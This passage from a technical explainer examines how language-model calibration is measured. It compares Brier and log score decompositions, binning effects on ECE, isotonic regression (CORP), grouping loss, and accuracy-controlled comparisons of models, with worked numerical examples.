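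The log terms can also be read directly as amounts of information. *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory* (Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen, 2010) explains this reading for river forecasts. The uncertainty term is the information a user lacks before seeing any forecast. Resolution is the correct information in the forecasts, and calibration error is the wrong information that comes with it. The Brier terms approximate the log terms, but the two versions of calibration error differ greatly when stated probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

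The older and newer models from the worked example have these log scores:

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.077 | +0.077 |
| Resolution | 0.126 | 0.028 | −0.099 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.693 | 0.500 | −0.193 |
| Log score in nats (lower is better) | 0.567 | 0.550 | −0.017 |

As with the Brier score, the newer model's total improves only because it answers more questions correctly, but the improvement is 3% instead of 13%. The newer model's two groups contributed equally to its Brier calibration error. Under the log score, the answers at 95% confidence contribute 0.056 and the answers at 80% contribute 0.021, because the log score penalizes an error at 95% so heavily.

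### When the two scores rank models differently

Suppose the newer model had stated a higher confidence on the 800 answers it gave at 95%, of which 680 were right, and nothing else had changed.

| Newer model's confidence on those 800 answers | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.166 | 0.550 |
| 96% | 0.168 | 0.570 |
| 99% | 0.174 | 0.715 |
| 100% | 0.176 | infinite |
| *Older model, for comparison* | 0.190 | 0.567 |

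One extra percentage point is enough to put the newer model behind the older one on the log score, but the newer model stays ahead on the Brier score even if it assigns 100% confidence to 120 wrong answers.

A wrong answer at 100% confidence has an infinite log penalty, so the average penalty stays infinite no matter how many later answers are right. Only the calibration error becomes infinite. Resolution stays at 0.028 because it depends only on how often each group of answers was right.

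Language models often state 100% confidence, so a tester who wants a finite log score has to cap the confidence. If the newer model states 100% on those 800 answers, a cap of 99% gives it a log score of 0.715 and a cap of 99.9% gives it 0.985. The size of the gap between two models' log scores can therefore depend on the tester's arbitrary choice of cap.

Brier and log scores can rank models differently even when the models are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two such models each get half of 1,000 questions right. The first states 75% confidence in half of its answers and 25% in the rest. The second states 100% confidence in 100 answers, all correct, 0% in another 100, all wrong, and 50% in the remaining 800. Lower is better on both scores. The first model has the better Brier score, 0.188 against 0.200, but the second has the better log score, 0.555 against 0.562. The log score penalises unjustified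 certainty more than the Brier score does, and it also gives more credit for certainty that turns out to be justified.

According to Bröcker, all strictly proper scores must rank two forecasters in the same order if both are calibrated, both predict the same events, and one's predictions can be imitated by adding random noise to the other's. The noisier forecaster then never has the higher resolution. If these conditions don't hold, the ranking may depend on the scoring rule. They usually don't hold for two language models judged on their own answers, because the models predict different events and are rarely both calibrated.

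Weijs and colleagues prefer the log score because it measures the information in a forecast, regardless of how anyone uses it. They interpret the Brier score as measuring how useful a forecast is to a population of users whose ratios of the cost of acting to the loss at risk are spread evenly. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned zero probability to what happened, which is more than most users would lose. In their example, a reservoir operator who prepared for a flow of exactly 200 cubic metres per second and got 210 might spill some water, but would not lose everything.

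### How binning and sample size affect calibration error

The worked examples treat each group's success rate as known. In a real test it is only an estimate from however many answers happen to fall in the group. This affects the ECE, whose formula for n answers sorted into bins is

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The result depends on how the tester draws the bins. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, of which 97% are right, and 500 at 95% confidence, of which 88% are right. Twenty bins of equal width keep the two values apart, and the ECE is 0.07. With ten bins, the tester must decide whether an answer at exactly 90% belongs to the bin above or the one below. If it goes below, the ECE is still 0.07. If it goes above, it joins the answers at 95%, the underconfidence and overconfidence cancel,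 and the ECE is zero.

The model in this example is contrived, but *Rescaling confidence* (2026) finds that most percentages stated by real models are also one of two or three round values, such as 95 and 100, which leaves most bins nearly empty. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. A difference of that size between two models could come from the choice of bins alone. When a model uses only a few values, the tester can avoid the problem by making each value its own group, as Murphy did.

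Merging bins never raises the ECE and can lower it, so wide bins tend to hide miscalibration. Narrow bins tend to exaggerate it, because each contains few answers and chance moves its accuracy away from the true rate. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model states 80% for every answer in a bin of 10, the share of correct answers will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. The average difference falls to about 3 points in a bin of 100 and about 1 point in a bin of 1,000. Since the ECE uses absolute gaps, bins that are too high by chance don't cancel out bins that are too low, and the model appears miscalibrated.

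The same noise inflates the calibration term of the Brier score. For each group, the expected inflation is aₖ(1 − aₖ) divided by the number of answers in the group. At 80% accuracy with 10 answers per group, that is 0.016, the same as the newer model's calibration error in the worked example. A tester who saw only that number could not tell noise from real miscalibration. The noise inflates resolution almost as much, because it also makes the groups look more different than they are.

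With K groups and n answers, noise adds at most K/(4n) to the Brier calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) similarly finds that, for a squared version of the ECE, the bias vanishes in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. The paper cites a recommendation that the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size, so a test with eight times as many questions would use only twice as many bins. Noise also complicates comparisons between models, because on the same questions it will usually add more to the calibration error of the model with more varied confidence. For example, a model that only reports 90% or 95% confidence has two groups, while one whose token probabilities vary continuously may fill all ten bins.

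Chance distorts the ECE most when a model is well calibrated, and those are the models an evaluator would most want to identify. If the true gap in a bin is 20 points, noise is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, but if the true gap is zero, noise can only widen it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirmed in simulations that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that it can lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method.

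*The Confidence Trap* (2026) illustrates the problem using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests for gender bias. The researchers drew 100 subsets at each of five sizes, from 50 to 500 sentences, and found that the ECE varied much more among the small subsets. The ECE is stable at 500 partly because the full set has only 771 sentences, so subsets that large overlap heavily. But overlap doesn't explain the instability of the small subsets, and a benchmark that reports calibration by subject may well have only 50 or 100 questions for some subjects.

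Some methods partly remedy this. The same simulations showed that bins with equal numbers of answers give better estimates than bins of equal width, though equal numbers are impossible when confidences are rounded percentages and half the answers share one value. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes learning a correction to the confidences on one set of answers and measuring how much it helps on another. A poor correction can only make this estimate too low, so noise no longer makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

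### Isotonic regression and the CORP method

Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data. It assumes that higher confidence never goes with a lower chance of being right, and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the results. The usual method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the answers by confidence and finds any group with a lower success rate than the group below it. It merges the two, gives them their combined success rate, and repeats until the success rate never falls as confidence rises.

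| Stated confidence | Right answers | Success rate | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 7 of 10 | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

Here the only violation is between the 60% and 70% groups. Together they have 12 right answers out of 20, so both get a rate of 60%.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, built a score decomposition on this algorithm and called it CORP, because its estimates are consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on pool-adjacent-violators. CORP uses Siegert's method of scoring the same answers three times, but with the pooled rates in place of each group's own success rate. In the table, the Brier score is 0.202 with the stated confidences, 0.194 with the pooled rates and 0.224 with the overall accuracy of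 66%. Miscalibration is therefore 0.202 − 0.194 = 0.008, and discrimination is 0.224 − 0.194 = 0.030. Murphy's formula gives higher values, 0.012 and 0.034, because it counts the dip at 70% as real miscalibration and resolution, while CORP treats it as chance.

CORP doesn't require choosing bins, its terms are never negative, and they add up exactly to the score even if every answer has a different confidence. When success rates never fall as confidence rises, the terms equal Murphy's. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the calibration of 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different depending on whether they used 9, 10 or 11 equal bins. In their simulations, CORP estimated the true success rates more accurately than the binning methods they compared it with, at every sample size.

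The assumption that success rates don't fall as stated confidence rises can also be wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that isotonic regression gives poorer results when the true curve goes down somewhere. An extreme case is the model described earlier that states 0% on every right answer and 100% on every wrong one. Murphy's formula gives this model the highest possible resolution, but CORP pools all its answers into one group, so its discrimination is zero.

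CORP also doesn't eliminate the inflation from small samples. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. The fitted curve follows some of the noise, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around the line of perfect calibration. They repeatedly simulate outcomes as if the model's stated probabilities were correct and refit the curve each time. If the model's actual curve stays inside the bands, chance alone could explain its distance from the line. The bands assume that the cases are independent, which may not be true of a benchmark with many variants of the same question.

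### Plotting miscalibration against discrimination

The CORP terms for the Niamey forecasts show why it helps to plot both. The frequency of rain gives every forecast an uncertainty term of 0.244.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical weather model, run 52 times | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.266 |
| The same model after statistical correction | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.232 |
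| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.234 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.206 |

The physical model, a leading European system, discriminated better than past rainfall frequencies did. But its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that it had the worst Brier score, worse than the 0.244 from giving the overall frequency of rain as the forecast every day.

In a plot with miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical, the best forecasts are at the top left. An increase in miscalibration raises the Brier score as much as an equal increase in discrimination lowers it, so forecasts with equal scores lie on parallel lines, which rise at 45 degrees when both axes use the same scale. The line through the origin marks the score from always forecasting the base rate. The physical model falls below this line, so it scores worse.

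These lines require a shared uncertainty term, which language models judged on their own answers don't have. On such a plot, the older model from the worked example would be at (0, 0.060) and the newer one at (0.016, 0.010). The newer model is further right and lower down, so a reader would think its Brier score was worse, when it is better. Dividing both of each model's terms by its own uncertainty term fixes the lines, which then mark equal Brier skill instead of equal Brier scores. Scoring the answer options also works, because the uncertainty term is then the same for every model.

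Resin used plots of this kind in the study of image classifiers described earlier. Histogram binning was the method that cut calibration error there but lowered accuracy and more than doubled the Brier score. It divides each class's predicted probabilities into a fixed number of bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the class's observed frequency in that bin. Gupta and Ramdas had recommended applying it to each class without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. On the same images, the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, isotonic regression with rescaling kept accuracy at 95.0% and slightly improved the Brier score, from 0.78 to 0.77 (with scores multiplied by 100). Its miscalibration was higher than histogram binning's, at 0.047 compared with 0.009, but its predictions were much better overall.

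The low figure for histogram binning also depends on checking one class at a time. When Resin repeated the analysis with a stricter definition of calibration, which requires the whole set of class probabilities to match the outcomes, histogram binning without rescaling had a large miscalibration term.

The study is a reason not to rank language models by calibration error alone, but it is not evidence that better calibration lowers a language model's accuracy. An image classifier picks the class with the highest probability, so changing the probabilities can change its answers. But if a tester changes a language model's "95%" to "85%" after it has answered, the answer stays the same, and so does the model's accuracy. Training a model to state better confidence could affect its answers, but Resin's classifiers were already trained and only their outputs changed.

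### Grouping loss

A model can be well calibrated on average even though its confidence is wrong for every question. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, give an example with four cases that a classifier scores at 90%. Two are certain to be positive and two have a 50% chance, and three of the four turn out positive. Relabelling 90% as 75% removes the calibration error, but 75% is too low for the first two cases and too high for the other two. Grouping loss is the loss that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. With squared error, it is 0.25² = 0.0625 for each of these four cases.

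This leads to a different split of the Brier score:

Brier = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Irreducible loss is the penalty that would remain if the model gave the true probability in every case. In the relabelled example, the average penalty is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is grouping loss and 0.125 is irreducible loss from the coin flips.

In Murphy's partition, uncertainty minus resolution gives the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss, but not each one separately. Low resolution can mean either that nobody could have predicted which answers would be right, or that the model ignored available clues. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that no recalibration can reduce grouping loss, because recalibration uses only the model's confidence score and can't separate cases that share one. They also stress that "irreducible"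 is relative to the information considered. If a tester knows only the subject of each question, differences between questions within a subject count as irreducible loss, but they count as grouping loss if the tester also considers the questions' wording.

Testers rarely know the true probability for each question, so they can't compute grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate it and found grouping loss in modern image and text classifiers, especially on data unlike their training data. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the approach to language models. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people, and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to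 accuracy overall, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

Yet the estimated grouping loss for this combination was only 0.21, compared with a calibration error of 1.34 and a Brier score of 11.43 (all multiplied by 100). This estimate is a lower bound, and small groups of questions have little effect on an average. A low estimate therefore does not rule out serious errors for some groups, and a tester who cares about a particular group has to examine it on its own. To correct such errors, Chen and colleagues recalibrated each group separately, which can reduce grouping loss because it uses information about the question that the confidence score lacks.

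### One response or many

The examples so far compare a model's confidence with whether a single response was right. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one response, while capability calibration compares it with the model's success rate over many attempts at the same question.

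Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts and states 60% confidence every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.24 when each response is scored as right or wrong, and zero when the stated confidence is compared with the success rate. Yang and colleagues prove that, whatever confidence the model states, the difference between the two scores is the average of μ(1 − μ) across questions, where μ is the success rate on each question.

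The difference can be large, and it varies with the test. Yang and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 responses per question and reported the expected score for choosing confidence at random. Calculated from that baseline, the average of μ(1 − μ) for the open model Olmo-3-7B was about 0.12 on GPQA, which has hard science questions, but only 0.02 on SimpleQA Verified, which has short factual questions. Even a perfect estimate of Olmo's success rate on each GPQA question would have an expected response Brier score of about 0.12.

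Which version to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to trust the answer on the screen needs response calibration. A company that wants to send each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it, or to decide how many attempts to pay for, needs the success rate. Yang and colleagues predicted whether at least one of k attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Olmo, they compared two methods. The first used the true outcome of a single response, and the second used a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activations to estimate the success rate. At one attempt, their mean squared errors were similar, at 0.035 and 0.037. At 64 attempts, the first method's error had risen to 0.080, while the second's had fallen to 0.015.

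The choice can also change how two equally accurate models compare. Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right, while another has a 50% chance on every question, and each states its true success rate on each question. Both have perfect Brier scores of zero when judged against success rates. When judged on single responses, the consistent model still scores zero, but the other scores 0.25 because its confidence is 50% whether the answer is right or wrong. Response calibration is therefore the version that matters for telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it needs only one response per question.

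## Why calibration scores favour the more accurate model

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets half of them right. Its ECE is 0.40. Its developer then teaches it more facts, and it gets 80% right, still at 90% confidence. Its ECE falls to 0.10, although it is no better at telling which of its answers are right. A leaderboard based on ECE would rank it higher for knowing more facts, which accuracy already measures.

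### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a model gives every answer the confidence q, and a fraction a of its answers are right. All the answers fall into one group, so

ECE = |a − q|

Under the Brier score, each right answer costs (1 − q)² and each wrong one costs q², so

Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Murphy's partition gives the same total. Resolution is zero, calibration error is (a − q)², uncertainty is a(1 − a), and the a² terms cancel. For a model that always states 90%:

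| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. While its accuracy is below 90%, the model is overconfident, and each extra right answer improves both its expected calibration error (ECE) and its Brier score. Above 90% accuracy the model is underconfident, so extra right answers worsen its ECE but still improve its Brier score. If its stated confidence were below 50%, extra right answers would worsen its Brier score.

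Most models vary their confidence, at least a little. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* extends the argument to two models that differ only in accuracy. Both have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with an average of μ₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with an average of μ₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, the ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

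ECE = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₀ − a = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

If the averages are 95% and 85%, every 10 points of accuracy take 0.09 off the ECE.

The effect is strong when confidence hardly responds to difficulty, as Michael and colleagues found with LifeEval. On its easiest questions, models stated 80.5% confidence on average when the true chance was 92.0%, and they became more overconfident as the questions got harder. If confidence changes much less than accuracy, most of the difference in accuracy between two models becomes a difference in ECE. This favours the more accurate model on hard tests, where both are overconfident, but can penalise it on easy ones.

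### Accuracy-controlled evaluation

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* measures how often this effect determines which of two models looks better calibrated. The researchers compared small and large versions of three open-weight families: Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). They also compared Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and GPT-OSS at high and low reasoning effort.

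The tests were two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and FreshQA), expert science questions (GPQA Diamond), the reasoning part of LiveBench, and three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The three measures of confidence were stated percentages, P(True), and agreement among ten sampled answers.

Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE, so bigger leads in accuracy tended to come with bigger leads in calibration. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy alone caused the ECE gaps, since stronger models might also be better at judging their answers. The researchers therefore built a framework called accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares each pair in three further ways.

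To see how the controls work, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and state 90% confidence in every answer. The stronger model gets 80 right and the weaker one 50. Both are right on 45 questions and both are wrong on 15. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, and a good control should remove this gap.

One control keeps only the questions on which the models had the same outcome. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it keeps the set

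{i : zᵢ(A) = zᵢ(B)}

In the example, this leaves 60 questions, of which both models got 45 right. Both now have an accuracy of 75% and an ECE of 0.15. In the real comparisons, this control kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

Another control keeps every question but reweights the stronger model's answers until its accuracy equals the weaker model's. If the stronger model has accuracy a(A) and the weaker one a(B), the weights are

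- a(B) / a(A) for each right answer
- (1 − a(B)) / (1 − a(A)) for each wrong answer

If each of the stronger model's 80 right answers has a weight of 0.625 and each of its 20 wrong answers has a weight of 2.5, the weighted totals are 50 right and 50 wrong. Its ECE then rises to 0.40, the same as the weaker model's.

The remaining control pools the two models' answers to each question and asks both models to rate every answer in the pool. If e(s) is a model's confidence that answer s is right, and y(s) is 1 if it is right and 0 if not, the Brier version is the average of

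(e(s) − y(s))²

over all the pooled answers. Suppose the question is the capital of Canada, and the models answer "Ottawa" and "Toronto". A model that gives Ottawa 90% and Toronto 20% has an average penalty of 0.025. One that gives them 40% and 80% has a penalty of 0.50. Two models that rate everything at 90% get identical scores.

The results for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, using stated percentages, show how much can depend on the control:

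| | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| ECE, no control | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| ECE, reweighted to equal accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| ECE, same-outcome questions | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| ECE, shared pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model looks much better calibrated on the raw figures and with a shared pool, but much worse after reweighting. The two models are nearly tied on same-outcome questions, though the ranking by ACE also reverses there.

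When small models were compared with large ones, 0% to 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the control, the score and the way of measuring confidence. One of the 53% figures came from ECE with stated percentages after reweighting, where 8 of 15 comparisons reversed (three model pairs on five datasets). When thinking and non-thinking modes were compared, the highest rate was 65%, which came from using a shared pool and measuring confidence by agreement among samples. A rate near 50% is roughly what one would expect if the raw and controlled rankings were unrelated.

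Chance explains some of the 265 reversals found in 720 comparisons. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of the reversals held up in at least 95% of the resamples, which is still about one comparison in six. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points. This fits the idea that accuracy drives the reversals, although the rate didn't keep climbing as the gap widened further.

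Reweighting can also reverse which model has the lower ECE when answers earn partial credit. On programming problems marked by the share of tests passed, the larger Qwen2.5 model's ECE was 8.0 points lower than the smaller model's before reweighting and 8.5 points higher afterwards.

Some of the figures need checking. For agreement among samples on GPQA, the larger Qwen2.5 has the same Brier score and ECE before and after reweighting, even though the weights should have moved its accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%. The Brier score could stay the same only if right and wrong answers had the same average penalty, and a copying error seems more likely.

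The study covers only open models and doesn't test whether a model that wins under ACE is more useful in practice, for example at deciding which questions to pass to a person. The researchers leave both gaps to future work. They recommend reweighting as the default control, same-outcome questions as a check on it, and the shared pool as a diagnostic.

### How reweighting can penalise a calibrated model

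The raw ECE describes the models in these examples correctly. A model that always states 90% and is right 80% of the time is better calibrated than one that always states 90% and is right half the time, and someone who takes its percentages at face value will be misled less. But it is a mistake to treat a lower ECE as evidence of better self-assessment. Reweighting is meant to prevent that mistake, but it fails a minimum requirement for such a control because it doesn't give a perfectly calibrated model a perfect score.

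The older model from the worked example has no calibration error. Suppose a tester compares it with a third model that gets 20% of the questions right. To reweight the older model from 50% to 20% accuracy, the tester counts each right answer as 0.4 of an answer and each wrong one as 1.6.

| Older model's confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 → 128 | 80 → 128 | 80% → 50% |
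| 30% | 180 → 72 | 420 → 672 | 30% → 9.7% |

Reweighting raises the perfectly calibrated model's ECE from zero to 0.23, though neither its answers nor its confidence changed. If the third model states 40% confidence on every question, its ECE is 0.20. Reweighting would therefore rank the third model as better calibrated than the perfectly calibrated one, and the result would count as a reversal.

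Statisticians know this problem as label shift: the proportions of the outcomes change, while the distribution of everything else given each outcome stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that it damages calibration. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe the remedy for medical classifiers that move to a population where a disease is more or less common. Besides reweighting the cases, the evaluator has to adjust each probability by Bayes' rule:

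new odds = old odds × (new odds of the outcome / old odds of the outcome)

For the older model, the odds of a right answer fall from 1:1 to 1:4, so the adjustment divides all its odds by four. Its 80% confidence is odds of 4:1, which become 1:1, or 50%. Its 30% confidence becomes 9.7%. Both match the reweighted success rates, so the ECE is zero again. ACE reweights the answers but leaves out this adjustment.

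Leaving out the Bayes adjustment can account for much of a reweighted score. When a tester reweights the newer model from 80% accuracy to the older model's 50%, its ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.41. If the model had stated its exact success rates of 85% and 60%, reweighting would still have given it an ECE of 0.28. The Bayes adjustment lowers the 0.41 to 0.24. This is twice the original 0.12 because the same error in the odds makes a bigger difference in percentage points nearer the middle of the scale. The adjustment guarantees a fair score only for a model that was calibrated before reweighting.

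Comparing models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong has a similar flaw. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, one always stating 80% confidence and the other always stating 50%. If they share 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, as before, their ECEs on those 60 questions are 0.05 and 0.25. On the 15 questions that both got wrong, the more accurate model is 30 points more confident. The ACE researchers suggest that higher confidence on shared errors can reveal more severe overconfidence, but here the difference arises even though neither model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a more accurate one is more confident overall, and unless its discrimination is perfect, some of that confidence will fall on wrong answers.

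The researchers justify reweighting by analogy with causal inference, where it balances groups of patients on traits they had before treatment. Correctness differs from those traits because each model produces its own right and wrong answers, and calibration is defined by how often the answers are right at each level of confidence. In Murphy and Winkler's framework, calibration concerns the distribution of outcomes given the forecast, whereas reweighting holds fixed the distribution of forecasts given the outcome.

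### Harder questions are not just fewer right answers

Reweighting also assumes that if a model were less accurate, the distribution of its confidence would stay the same within its right answers and within its wrong ones. A similar assumption is plausible in medicine, because a disease causes much the same symptoms however common it is. It is less plausible for language models, because the difficulty of a question affects both whether the model answers correctly and how confident it is.

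The assumption can be tested because label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, as *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out. If the AUROC changes, something other than label shift has happened. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, lowered accuracy in two ways and got different results. The study tested open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, using token probabilities as confidence. The AUROC for the main group of seven models averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half as high.

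Grimbly first discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. As expected, the gap in AUROC remained. Grimbly then lowered English accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions, those that thousands of other models most often got wrong. The gap nearly vanished, because English confidence also ranked answers poorly on hard questions. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54. Making the questions harder changed the models' confidence in a way that reweighting correct and incorrect answers can't reproduce.

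Comparing with only the hard English questions also reversed the calibration result. The models' ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than on all the English questions. But it was 0.09 lower than on the hard English questions with matching accuracy, because the models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly.

Matching on accuracy can hide a real difference too. When Grimbly compared the languages at equal English difficulty, between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how the study measured difficulty and weighted the questions. But accuracy was lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so Grimbly could not determine whether the models' confidence was weaker in those languages or the questions were harder for them. The study recommends reporting both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, and stating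 which questions and measure of difficulty the adjustment used.

### What the controls can establish

ACE is still good evidence against the common inference that a larger model's lead in ECE shows it is better at judging its answers. If the lead disappears when both models have the same mix of right and wrong answers, it can't by itself support that inference. This doesn't establish that the smaller model is better calibrated.

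The reweighted Brier score also has a clear meaning of its own. At a common accuracy t, it is

t × (average penalty on right answers) + (1 − t) × (average penalty on wrong answers)

so it shows how a model's confidence behaves on each kind of answer, without letting a large number of right answers hide what happens on the wrong ones. For the larger Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.205 before reweighting and 0.387 after. Working backwards, its average penalty was about 0.04 when it was right and 0.64 when it was wrong. A penalty of 0.64 is what an answer would get if the model stated 80% and was wrong. Anyone who has to catch the model's errors would want to know this, and the raw ECE of 0.206 doesn't reveal it.

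The shared pool avoids the main objection to the other two controls. Both models rate the same statements, so the share of true statements is the same for both, and nobody selects or reweights the statements by outcome. A model with calibrated ratings gets a perfect calibration score. However, the pool mixes a model's own answers with another model's, so the result may not carry over to the model's confidence in its own answers. For a question about calibration, the shared pool still seems a sounder default than reweighting, although the ACE researchers recommend the opposite.

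All three controls also depend on which two models are compared. The questions kept, the target accuracy and the pool of answers can all change from pair to pair, so the results don't give a single ranking of many models.

### Comparing models without matching them

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes an alternative calibration measure, the conditional kernel calibration error. It compares the distribution of outcomes given each prediction with the distribution a calibrated model would have, and depends less than other measures on how often a model makes each prediction. In the paper's experiments, it ranked models more consistently. It still doesn't measure discrimination.

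Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measures that separation and adjusts it for accuracy by division. The measure is

I(correctness; confidence) / H(a)

The numerator, called mutual information, measures how much knowing the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The denominator is the entropy of the model's accuracy. For grouped confidence values, the ratio equals the log score's resolution divided by its uncertainty term. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.18 for the older model and 0.06 for the newer one.

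Cacioli applied the measure to four open models of about 8 or 9 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the least accurate model, the base version of Llama 3 8B (47.8% accuracy), scored highest, at 0.300, and the most accurate, Gemma 2 9B (62.7%), scored lowest, at 0.151. The measure's ranking of the four models matched their ranking by how much their accuracy on answered questions improved when they abstained on low-confidence ones. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and on a second dataset the measure had no rank correlation with accuracy.

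An earlier version of Cacioli's study reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and this confidence measure. The grading program had marked many long but correct answers wrong, and the relationship disappeared once this was corrected. The correction raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 13 points and moved it from first to third on the confidence measure. Grading errors can therefore distort a comparison of confidence even if the measure adjusts for accuracy.

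Reporting accuracy and ECE side by side is not enough either. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) show this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* with a deliberately useless method. They measured an image classifier's average accuracy on one set of pictures, then used that number as the classifier's confidence in every prediction on another set. They compared the result with temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's internal scores by a fitted constant before converting them to probabilities.

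| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.654 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.568 |
| Same confidence for every prediction | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.447 |

The constant has by far the best ECE and doesn't reduce accuracy, but both of its proper scores are worse than the original classifier's. Chidambaram and Ge note that many influential papers, including early ones on language models, reported mainly or only accuracy and calibration error, which could not have revealed the flaw in such a method.

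One proposal is that researchers choose a proper scoring rule and report both its total and the calibration error that corresponds to it. For the Brier score, this error is the squared gap between confidence and success rate. The ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, doesn't correspond to any rule of the kind the proposal covers.

Some researchers also recommend that the total cover all the answer options, not just the chosen one. Otherwise a model that answers "banana" to every question with 0% confidence can score almost perfectly despite always being wrong.

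Their last proposal is a diagram that plots accuracy against confidence and draws a band around the curve. The width of the band is the part of the score that isn't due to calibration error, so a model that always states the same confidence gets a wide band even if it is on the line of perfect calibration. The diagram also shows how often the model uses each level of confidence, so readers can ignore miscalibration at levels it rarely states.

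These proposals suit multiple-choice tests better than free-text answers. In the worked example, scoring all four options gives the newer model a better total but a worse calibration error. Readers can see from these two numbers, without reweighting anything, that the newer model predicts the right option much better but its probabilities are less trustworthy.

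## How training can raise accuracy and harm calibration

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses a proper scoring rule, but later stages often score only whether the answer is right. A model can therefore become more accurate late in training while its confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers to trust. Calibration error and discrimination don't always worsen together, and the decline is easier to see on subjects the model wasn't trained on.

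### Pretraining and the log score

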